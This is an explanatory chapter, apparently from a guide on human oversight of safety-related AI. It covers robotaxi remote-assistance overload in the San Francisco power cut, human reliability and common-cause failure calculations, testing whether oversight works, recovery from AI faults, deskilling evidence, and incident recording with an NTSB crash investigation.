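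Now suppose a power cut means all 20 cars need help at the same time. The overseer responds to the first immediately, but the last waits 38 minutes, and the average wait is 19 minutes. The manager could not have foreseen these delays from the average workload.

A larger pool of overseers does not solve the problem. If 10 overseers share 200 cars, they can cover for each other when a few cars happen to need help at the same time. But if a power cut leaves all 200 cars needing help at once, the last one still waits 38 minutes. To keep every wait to four minutes or less, the original fleet would need seven overseers instead of one, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

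Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for real fleets. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first request confirmation from a human agent that it can go, and it waits for the answer.

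Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the agents' answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company classed as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to move the rest. Waymo's filing shows far fewer stalled cars than the 1,500-plus described by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, whose figure roughly matches the number of stops. Waymo attributes some of the stops to heavy traffic and other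 causes.

The delays affected other people in the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for dispatchers, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

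The hotline for stuck cars became overloaded at the same time as remote assistance and for the same reason, so the city lost its second way of reaching a person just when the first had slowed down. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which would have made it even harder to contact the cars. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

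Both sides have an interest in how people read these numbers. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules, while the city was asking for rules. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, which itself increased emergency calls by about 40 per cent. But both sides agree that requests surged, answers slowed and cars blocked the road.

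Waymo's staffing method helps to explain why. According to its letter to the senator, the company uses request rates by city and time of day, together with projected mileage, to make sure it has enough agents. That works for a busy Friday evening, but average request rates don't account for a citywide power cut. Waymo also spreads its agents over four centres in the United States and the Philippines so that the others can take over if one fails, but this does not protect it against a sudden rise in requests.

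Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who responds to one car at a time may not be able to see that the order matters.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the confirmation requests as a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they ask less often, and has added an alert for sudden rises in requests. These changes reduce the need for human agents instead of adding more. That is probably the only affordable approach for a large fleet, but it removes a human check, so it is safe only if the cars handle dark signals well without one. The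 7,000 crossings are encouraging, though Waymo does not say how many an agent confirmed.

Waymo can also take its cars off the road. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused all service in San Francisco ahead of forecast storms, after its cars had caused traffic backups in floods the week before. This works when somebody sees the emergency coming. For earthquakes, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants companies to prove in advance that they can handle such an event (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

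A fast answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore unsafe advice.

### How much credit a human response earns

Safety engineers measure a barrier's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. A barrier that fails 1 time in 100 makes the accident it guards against 100 times rarer.

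Engineers can estimate a valve's reliability from test records. For a person, they use human reliability analysis. An analyst divides the task into steps, estimates the chance of an error at each, and adjusts the estimates for conditions such as workload, training and display design.

Suppose the separator's operator has a 3 per cent chance of missing the alarm, a 5 per cent chance of misreading the situation and a 2 per cent chance of operating the wrong valve. She must get all three steps right, so her chance of failure is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 10 per cent. If 50 other alarms are sounding and each error becomes twice as likely, the chance of failure rises to about 19 per cent.

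Analysts call such conditions performance shaping factors, and Ringstad and colleagues point out that AI can be one of them. A tool that works out the state of the plant could help an operator facing a flood of alarms. But operators may lose their skill at tasks the AI normally does for them, which would make them less reliable when the AI fails.

Available time is one of the strongest influences on how reliably people intervene. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, estimated that a control-room crew would fail to diagnose an abnormal event 1 time in 10 if it had 10 minutes, 1 in 100 with 20 minutes and 1 in 1,000 with 30. These estimates rest largely on expert judgement rather than measurement, but they show why designers are reluctant to rely on people in the first minutes of an event.

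The tenfold cap on credit for a human response, described in the previous part, applies however good the analysis looks, so the company has to assume that the operator fails at least 1 time in 10. The cap is reasonable even for a skilled crew, because real emergencies are too rare to show whether an operator fails 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 100, and an analyst who wants the lower figure can usually find assumptions that produce it.

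A second reviewer helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 1 error in 10 and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 error in 100 will get past both. But if they look at the same screen and both tend to trust the AI, the second may miss nearly everything that the first missed. The EU's AI Act requires a second person to check the results of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must verify each match "separately" before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control, according to the text reproduced in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who has already seen the first one's answer adds much less.

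### When one fault disables both barriers

The same problem can affect an operator and an automatic trip. Suppose the separator's AI makes a dangerous error once every 10 years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years, which sounds very safe.

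But suppose the company saved money by connecting the operator's alarm to the trip's level sensor. If the sensor sticks, the trip does not act and the alarm does not sound. Suppose a shared fault like this disables both barriers in 5 per cent of demands. In the other 95 per cent they fail independently, as before:

(0.1 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.005 a year

The company should now expect an accident at each separator about once every 200 years, 50 times as often as before. Across 40 separators, that is about one every five years instead of one every 250.

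Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared fault, so better training would barely reduce it. Even if the operator failed only 1 time in 100, the risk would still be about 0.005. Reducing the shared faults from 5 per cent of demands to 1 per cent would cut it to about 0.0011, so a second sensor would help the company far more than a better operator would.

Five per cent is an assumption, and a well-designed plant should do much better. But even a shared fault in 1 of every 1,000 demands would double the original figure. Shared faults are easy to overlook because they can come from outside the equipment. For example, one technician may have calibrated two separate sensors with the same faulty instrument.

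This calculation leaves out the possibility that one event will both make cars need help and weaken the human response, as the San Francisco power cut did. An engineer who had multiplied the chance of a car needing help by the chance of an agent being busy, using figures from ordinary days, would have got a misleadingly small number.

### Does required oversight give false assurance?

Some critics argue that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because the promise of a human check reassures everybody, and that the person overseeing the algorithm then takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Similarly, after a fatal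 collision involving an Uber test car in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight where a reviewer is formally in charge but cannot judge independently in practice. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or a reason to object. Manheim and Homewood likewise warn that a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided adds only a "veneer" of oversight. Ringstad and colleagues make the same point about major accidents, criticising plans that treat people as the ultimate barrier.

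The separator example shows how this can increase the risk. Suppose managers remove the trip because a trained operator now oversees the AI. Even if the operator performs as well as before, failing 1 time in 10, removing the trip multiplies the expected number of accidents by 100, from 0.0001 to 0.01 a year.

Green's first claim is too broad for safety-related systems. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial missed no more cancers with AI support than with standard reading, and many industrial alarms leave plenty of time to respond. People are much less reliable when they have to catch rare errors quickly and without an independent signal. His second claim is harder to answer because it does not depend on how good the overseer is. It applies wherever a company can satisfy a rule by naming an overseer without checking whether that person can do the job.

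Critics and defenders of oversight propose similar remedies. Green wanted public bodies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can exercise effective control, provided that somebody designs the system for it and makes a substantive argument that it works. They note that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to follow, as a fuel-injection pump does, engineers set strict limits in advance and leave the person out of the loop.

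### Testing whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has received training. Or researchers can test people at work by having them monitor the AI for a set time and recording whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

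Checklists take little effort, but a system can pass one even if its oversight does not work. For example, it may have a stop button that takes 130 seconds to have an effect when the process allows only 120. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible.

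Kasneci and Kasneci propose several measurements that a company can make during normal work. The table adds timed drills, which test the condition stated at the start of this part.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that overseers catch | Whether they notice wrong outputs | Overseers may be more alert if they expect a test |
| Average review time | Whether they have time to check anything | A long review is not always a careful one |
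| Override and escalation rates | Whether they ever disagree with the AI | A low rate has more than one explanation |
| Timed drills | Whether the whole response fits the process safety time | The crew may have rehearsed the scenario |

Override rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 outputs and reject 10, so both approve 99 per cent. The first overseer's AI made 10 errors, and she caught them all. The second overseer's AI made 50, and he missed 40. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly say that a high approval rate can reflect either a good model or a ceremonial review. The company can tell the two cases apart by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted.

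Even a well-designed test needs many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an operator fails less than 1 time in 10, a company needs 29 drills in a row without a failure, which is feasible on a simulator over a year or so. Showing that she fails less than 1 time in 100 takes 299 such drills, which is hardly practical for one operator and is another argument for the cap on credit.

Langer and colleagues list further difficulties. Good tests need people who know how to run experiments, and small companies may not be able to afford them. Results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, since a software update or a change of staff could make old results useless. In some fields, nobody can say for certain which outputs were wrong. A hiring system, for example, can be fair by one definition and unfair by another.

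That last problem is much smaller for safety-related systems, where liquid either reaches the compressor or does not. A company that claims its operators reduce risk tenfold should therefore be able to support that claim with drill results. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments when it gives no clear answer. This is sensible when little is at stake. Where the operator counts as a barrier against a major accident, a checklist is useful mainly for rejecting bad arrangements early, since adding up the five durations on paper can show that a response is too slow without an experiment.

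The tests also have to cover emergencies. A test in which one Waymo agent answered one car would probably have gone well in November 2025, however often it was repeated. The weakness appeared only when requests surged across a district while the emergency services were trying to get through on the hotline. SFMTA has asked California's regulators to require driverless car companies to produce emergency plans and test them with the city, first in tabletop exercises and, where the city requests it, on the road. It wants the requirements to grow with the size of the fleet.

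## Recovering: limiting harm, working without the AI and restoring it

Closing the separator's inlet stops the level from rising, but it does not return the platform to normal. Liquid may already be in the gas line, production has stopped, and nobody yet knows why the AI closed the outlet valve. The crew and engineers still have to:

1. limit the remaining harm
2. establish the true state of the process
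3. find other decisions that the same fault may have affected
4. run the process on the fallback
5. decide whether the AI may return.

These steps often overlap. A rig on thrusters needs its fallback within seconds, while engineers may still be finding affected decisions weeks later.

### Limiting harm and checking the true state

The crew first limit any harm that is still developing. If liquid has entered the gas line, they stop the compressor, drain the line and keep people away in case of a leak. They can do this without knowing what went wrong with the AI, so they should not wait for a diagnosis.

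They then need to find out the plant's actual condition. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warns that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose sand has been slowly blocking the separator's outlet, and the AI has kept the level normal by gradually opening the valve from 50 per cent to 80 over several weeks. The operator can see the problem only in the valve position. If she restarts the process at full flow with the valve at its old setting, the vessel will start to fill again.

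Building this picture takes time. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failed AI has had no such preparation, and the separator's process safety time is only 20 minutes. The operator therefore has to reach a safe state on limited information and complete the picture afterwards.

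### Why a wrong output can outlast the AI

Disconnecting an AI stops it from producing new outputs but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. The separator crew can reverse a bad valve command by opening the valve. A bad maintenance plan is harder to undo, because people may have copied its dates into other schedules and sent technicians elsewhere. Markussen and colleagues warn that AI planning could lead companies to skip necessary maintenance. They also expect companies to use AI to write operating procedures, perhaps with too little human checking. A mistake in such a procedure remains until somebody finds it, even if the company has stopped using the AI.

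Suppose the company uses a second AI system to schedule tests of its high-level trips. Each trip develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.02 a year, and only a test reveals it. The trip's average probability of failure on demand is roughly the fault rate times the test interval, divided by two. With a test every year, this is:

0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01

If the planner wrongly extends the interval to three years, the figure becomes:

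0.02 × 3 / 2 = 0.03

By the end of the third year, the chance that a particular trip has failed is almost 6 per cent. This risk falls only when a technician tests the trip and repairs it if necessary. Switching off the planner does not reduce it.

### Tracing and reversing affected decisions

Engineers find the affected decisions by working forwards from the fault. Suppose a faulty version of the AI planner ran from 1 March to 10 June and made 600 scheduling decisions. The engineers discover that it misread the service records of valves from one supplier, which narrows the search to 90 decisions. Fifty of these postponed tests that are not yet due, so a human planner can restore the old dates. The other 40 tests are overdue, and technicians do the most safety-critical ones first.

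The engineers also have to check what other people did because of those 90 decisions. For example, a manager may have approved less frequent inspections of the compressor, assuming that the trip had passed a recent test. Until the engineers know the cause, they have to treat all 600 decisions as suspect.

The company can do this search only if it knows which version of the AI produced each output and what data the AI used. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends configuration management, which means recording and controlling every version of every component. For AI, this covers the data, the development of the algorithm and any third-party code, as well as the hardware and ordinary software.

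Restoring the whole maintenance plan from February would be quicker than checking individual decisions, but it would also delete good changes, such as an urgent repair that someone added in April. Restoring it all makes sense when the plan has changed little or when engineers cannot tell good changes from bad ones. Otherwise, they need to review the changes one by one.

Some effects cannot be reversed. Technicians can do a missed oil change late, but this will not repair a bearing that has already worn out. Radiologists can reread a mammogram that an AI scored too low, but if they find a cancer, it has had months to grow. For decisions like these, a company can build in a delay, for example by holding every cancellation the AI proposes for a week so that a planner can object before it takes effect.

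### Working without the AI

A fallback has to last as long as the repair takes, which may be weeks. The separator's conventional controller can run indefinitely with no extra staff. The AI maintenance planner is harder to replace. If it schedules 200 tasks a week and the company's two human planners can each schedule 40, the backlog grows by 120 tasks a week and reaches 360 after three weeks. The planners therefore have to schedule the safety-critical tasks first and tell managers which work will wait. When the AI is restored, they will be tempted to let it clear the backlog all at once, but its outputs need the closest checking at that point.

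The failure of a British air traffic system on 28 August 2023 shows how much recovery depends on the fallback's capacity. The system, which was conventional automation rather than AI, processed flight plans for NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control. One plan contained two places with the same code, which the software could not handle. The main system shut itself down, and its backup, which ran the same software, failed on the same plan seconds later.

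Controllers could still see every aircraft, and they had about four hours of flight plans stored. Staff then entered new plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS limited flights to the number controllers could safely handle. The fallback kept people safe, but cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The 2024 final report of an independent review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority found weaknesses in how NATS had staffed the recovery. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home. The restart had to be done on site, and the journey took about an hour and a half. Standard restarts did not work, and NATS did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. Engineers got the system running again only after the manufacturer helped them identify the flight plan that had caused the failure.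 NATS then eased the restrictions over several hours.

A company that relies on a fallback should therefore know how much work the fallback can handle, how long it can last, and who can repair the main system on the worst day of the year. In the power cut that affected Waymo, too, the cars needed more help than the people available could provide.

### Deciding whether the AI may return

Before the AI returns to service, engineers should be able to explain its failure or at least identify the conditions in which it occurs. To explain the failure, they need to reproduce it and trace it to a cause. On the separator, they could feed the recorded sensor data to an offline copy of the AI and see whether it closes the valve again. If they cannot fully explain the failure, they may still be able to restrict the AI to conditions in which it works. For example, if tests show that it fails only at inflows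 above 120 cubic metres an hour, the company might let it operate below 100 and use an independent flow meter to enforce the limit. A single incident is not enough to set such a limit, because the AI could fail in other conditions too.

Replaying the incident can mislead engineers if the AI doesn't always give the same output for the same input. Markussen and colleagues say this inconsistency makes AI harder to qualify and maintain. Suppose the fault appears in 1 replay in 20. The chance that 20 replays all miss it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. The engineers would need 59 replays, all without the fault, to be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate was below 1 in 20.

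They then need a tested correction or a rollback to an earlier version. Markussen and colleagues say that software modifications quite commonly have unwanted side effects, because complex data flows hide how parts of a program depend on each other. A hurried correction may therefore introduce a new fault that testing misses, while the earlier version's weaknesses are at least known.

Rollback works best when the failure began with an update. If the AI closed the valve because no version had learned about surges, the earlier version will probably do the same, so engineers should replay the incident on that version too. They also have to restore everything the earlier version needs. If a technician has since changed the flow meter's units from litres a second to cubic metres an hour, the old model will read an inflow of 28 litres a second as 100.

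Even after a successful correction, the AI should first return to limited operation under closer watch. It could start by calculating valve positions without moving the valve, while engineers compare them with the conventional controller's. It could then control the valve within a narrow range, with an operator assigned to watch it. The company should end this period after the AI has handled a set number of surges, however long that takes. If surges occur about once a month at random, a one-week trial has a 79 per cent chance of including none, and a trial without surges would show very little about the correction.

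Finally, a named person needs the authority to refuse to restore the AI. This person should understand the evidence, be reachable at night and have no bonus tied to production. The AI should stay off until they agree to restart it. Otherwise, someone has to win an argument to keep it off, probably against colleagues who can say exactly how much each day without it costs.

### The pressure to restart early

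Restarting an AI before anyone has found the cause of its failure usually seems to work. Suppose a surge triggers the fault in the separator's AI once every 10 years. If the crew reconnect the AI unchanged, the chance of a trouble-free first month is more than 99 per cent. An engineer who objected to the restart will then look overcautious, and it will be harder to object next time. Across 40 separators with the same AI, however, the fault would appear about four times a year.

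The pressure to turn the AI back on is also partly reasonable, because keeping it off can be dangerous. A tired crew running a plant by hand may make more mistakes than a slightly faulty AI would, and a hospital that stops using a good screening tool may miss cancers. Whoever decides has to compare the risk of using the AI with the risk of the fallback over the time the repair will take. That comparison depends heavily on how well people can still do the work themselves.

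### How automation removes the practice its backup needs

Bainbridge argues that automating a process can make its human operator more important but less able to help. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person must take over when the automation fails, but gets little practice because failures are rare.

Operators first lose the finer points of physical skill, such as how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge says that an experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become an inexperienced one. On the separator, such an operator may open the valve too far, see the level fall too fast and not know whether the fault or her own mistake caused it.

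Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone is not enough. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

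### The colonoscopy evidence

A colonoscopy study gives some evidence that experts can get worse at working without AI soon after they start using it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

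*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

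| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI support may become less motivated and focused without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The detection rate with the AI on was also lower than before the AI was introduced, although that difference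 was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in the patients could explain this, but so could doctors becoming less attentive whether the AI was on or off.

The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, so part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and, in a reply to published letters, call their work "hypothesis-generating".

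A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the change was not significant after adjustment. They gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

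The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent. The studies also measured different situations. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had gone, and suggest that any loss may disappear with time. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, which is closer to what happens when an AI suddenly fails. A company planning for an outage should therefore treat the Polish result as a warning, but it cannot use the six-point fall as an estimate.

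### What drills and manual operation preserve

Research on pilots gives a better idea of which skills need practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had largely kept their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

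Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly regularly. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different automatic systems. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, yet the group's control skills were mostly intact. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and their errors on this task were more serious. On 5 of 32 occasions they missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet, with an average error of 4,686 feet in those cases. The study was small and had no measurements from before the pilots used automation, but its findings agree with the earlier result.

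Drills should therefore concentrate on thinking. Turning the separator's valve by hand is relatively easy. Operators need more practice at working out the true level from conflicting readings, remembering which of the AI's tasks the fallback does not cover, and restarting the process in the right order.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them simulator practice. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to practise general problem-solving methods. Manual operation on the real plant keeps people familiar with its quirks, but a company will normally allow it only when conditions are calm, so operators need the simulator to practise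 handling surges.

Hospitals could similarly schedule practice with the AI off and keep separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it, as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend in a letter about the Polish study. They argue that doctors can reasonably give some of their work to AI, provided that hospitals preserve the skills needed when it fails.

The Polish study gives reason to doubt this remedy. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of the examinations without it, far more manual practice than most companies would schedule. If the AI caused the fall in detection, regular work without it was not enough to prevent the decline. In that case, separate records are at least as important as the practice, because they would show a hospital that its doctors were finding fewer adenomas on days without AI.

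A drill can also test the rest of the recovery. The platform could disconnect the AI maintenance planner without warning on a quiet day, ask staff to find every decision it made in the past month, and see how many safety-critical tasks they can schedule by hand before the end of the shift.

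## Records and incident investigation

Engineers can sometimes return an AI to service before they fully understand its failure. Investigators must still establish what happened, why the barriers did not stop it, and whether anybody had a real chance to intervene. How much they can find out depends largely on what the company chose to record before the failure.

### What to record

To reconstruct an event such as the separator's closed outlet valve, investigators need several kinds of record.

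| Record | On the separator | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Flow, pressure and level readings, both as the sensors sent them and as the AI received them | Whether the AI had bad data or misused good data |
| Model and software versions | The AI model, its settings and the software around it | Which system to test, and which other separators use it |
| Outputs | Each valve command, and the valve's actual position | Whether the AI gave the command and the valve followed it |
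| Monitor alarms | When each alarm sounded and when somebody silenced it | Whether the operator had a warning |
| The overseer's screen | The values and messages on display at each moment | What the operator could have known |
| Human actions and reasons | Button presses, phone calls and the operator's own account | What she tried to do and why |
| Synchronised times | One clock for every record | The order of events and the length of each delay |

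Clock errors can change the apparent timing and order of events. Suppose an AI closes a valve, an alarm sounds, and the operator reopens the valve 30 seconds after the alarm. If the alarm system's clock is one minute slow, she seems to have taken 90 seconds to respond. If it is one minute fast, she seems to have acted before the alarm.

Many systems log only their outputs. On the separator, such a log might contain a command to close the valve at 14:00 and nothing else relevant before liquid reached the gas line at 14:20. The log would be the same whether the operator was asleep, saw a normal level on her screen throughout, or pressed an override button that relied on a computer that had frozen. Investigators cannot tell from the outputs whether she could have intervened, because that depends on what she saw, what she could do and how much time she had.

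An operator's reasons for her decisions are the hardest thing to record. She can't write them down during an incident, and her memory of them may change once she learns how it ended. Investigators therefore need to interview her soon afterwards and compare her account with the other records.

### Why replay can fail

When engineers replay an incident, an AI whose outputs vary may not repeat its mistake. They can reduce this problem by recording more than the inputs. If the AI uses a memory of recent readings, they need to record the contents of that memory. For a language model, they need to record the full text it received, its settings and the seed used for any random choices. Even then, different hardware can round numbers slightly differently, which may be enough to change one word and everything after it.

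A changed model is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a supplier runs the maintenance planner's model on its own computers and replaces it in May. A test in June shows how the new model behaves, which may reveal little about why the old one postponed a valve test in March. The company can require the supplier to keep old versions, but it should also save the original outputs in case the supplier doesn't.

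Replay also cannot show the effects of different actions by the AI, however good the records are. If engineers run a corrected controller on the recorded surge, it may open the outlet valve at once, but the recorded level will keep rising because the valve was shut in the real event. From that moment, the recorded inputs no longer match the controller's actions, and engineers need a simulation to estimate what would have happened next.

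### Three kinds of recorder

Aviation has the best-known solution, and engineers have adapted or proposed similar recorders for automated cars and robots.

| Recorder | What it stores | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | At least 25 hours of flight data, plus 2 hours of cockpit sound, or 25 hours on many newer airliners | Where the pilots were looking |
| Automated-driving data storage | The times of events, such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over | Continuous sensor data and the causes of the car's decisions |
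| Ethical black box | A robot's sensor data, actions and internal decisions | What the people around the robot saw and understood |

Flight recorders are useful partly because regulators specify what they must store, the hardware can survive a crash, and independent investigators have a right to the data.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a much simpler record. That record is good evidence of whether the driver or the car was in control, but investigators can't tell from it why a car failed to brake.

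Winfield and Jirotka proposed the third and most ambitious device in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They wanted all robots and autonomous systems to carry one, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. However, a neural network's "internal decision" may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The device would also raise privacy problems in places such as care homes, where a robot would constantly record the residents.

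### An investigation from evidence to findings

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how investigators work with incomplete records. It examines two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 miles an hour. The two crashes killed three people. Both Ford drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

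**Preserving the evidence.** Investigators need to secure records before anyone repairs, restarts or overwrites the system. On the separator, this means copying the logs and the AI model before engineers correct the fault. The NTSB removed recording modules from the Ford cars, but to read them it needed help from Ford and a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have told whether BlueCruise was on.

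Even so, the San Antonio car's main BlueCruise module contained nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police photographs and video showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. The NTSB could not determine why the recording had failed.

Because that module was empty, investigators built the timeline from the airbag system, the driver-monitoring camera and a programme that sent driver-attention data to Ford. They had to match the clocks of the camera and the programme.

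| Time before the San Antonio crash | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The car warns the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | The car warns him again |
| 5 seconds to impact | He looks at the central screen for 4 seconds in total and at the road for 1 |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 74.7 miles an hour, and neither he nor the car has braked |

**Testing explanations.** In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a single image from its camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver in a similar car look at a phone held in that position, and the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen too. The test showed that the attention data could not rule out that the Philadelphia driver was looking at a phone, though it did not prove that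 she was.

**Finding out which barriers failed and why.** The San Antonio driver was distracted and did not notice the stationary car. The monitoring system rated him as attentive until the crash because its five-second timer restarted whenever he glanced at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 miles an hour, to avoid false alarms. NTSB thought the emergency braking system probably could not handle the conditions either. The driver was therefore the only barrier likely to work, and the system for monitoring his attention was weak.

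**Issuing findings.** A useful finding separates what investigators know from what they consider probable. The NTSB states as fact that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 miles an hour over the limit, but calls phone use only "likely". In both cases, it gives the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and lists weaknesses in the car among the contributing factors.

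Much of this evidence existed only because Ford chose to collect it. US rules require event recorders to store data such as speed, but not whether partial automation was on. European rules also require new cars to record the state of their safety systems.

### The Tempe collision

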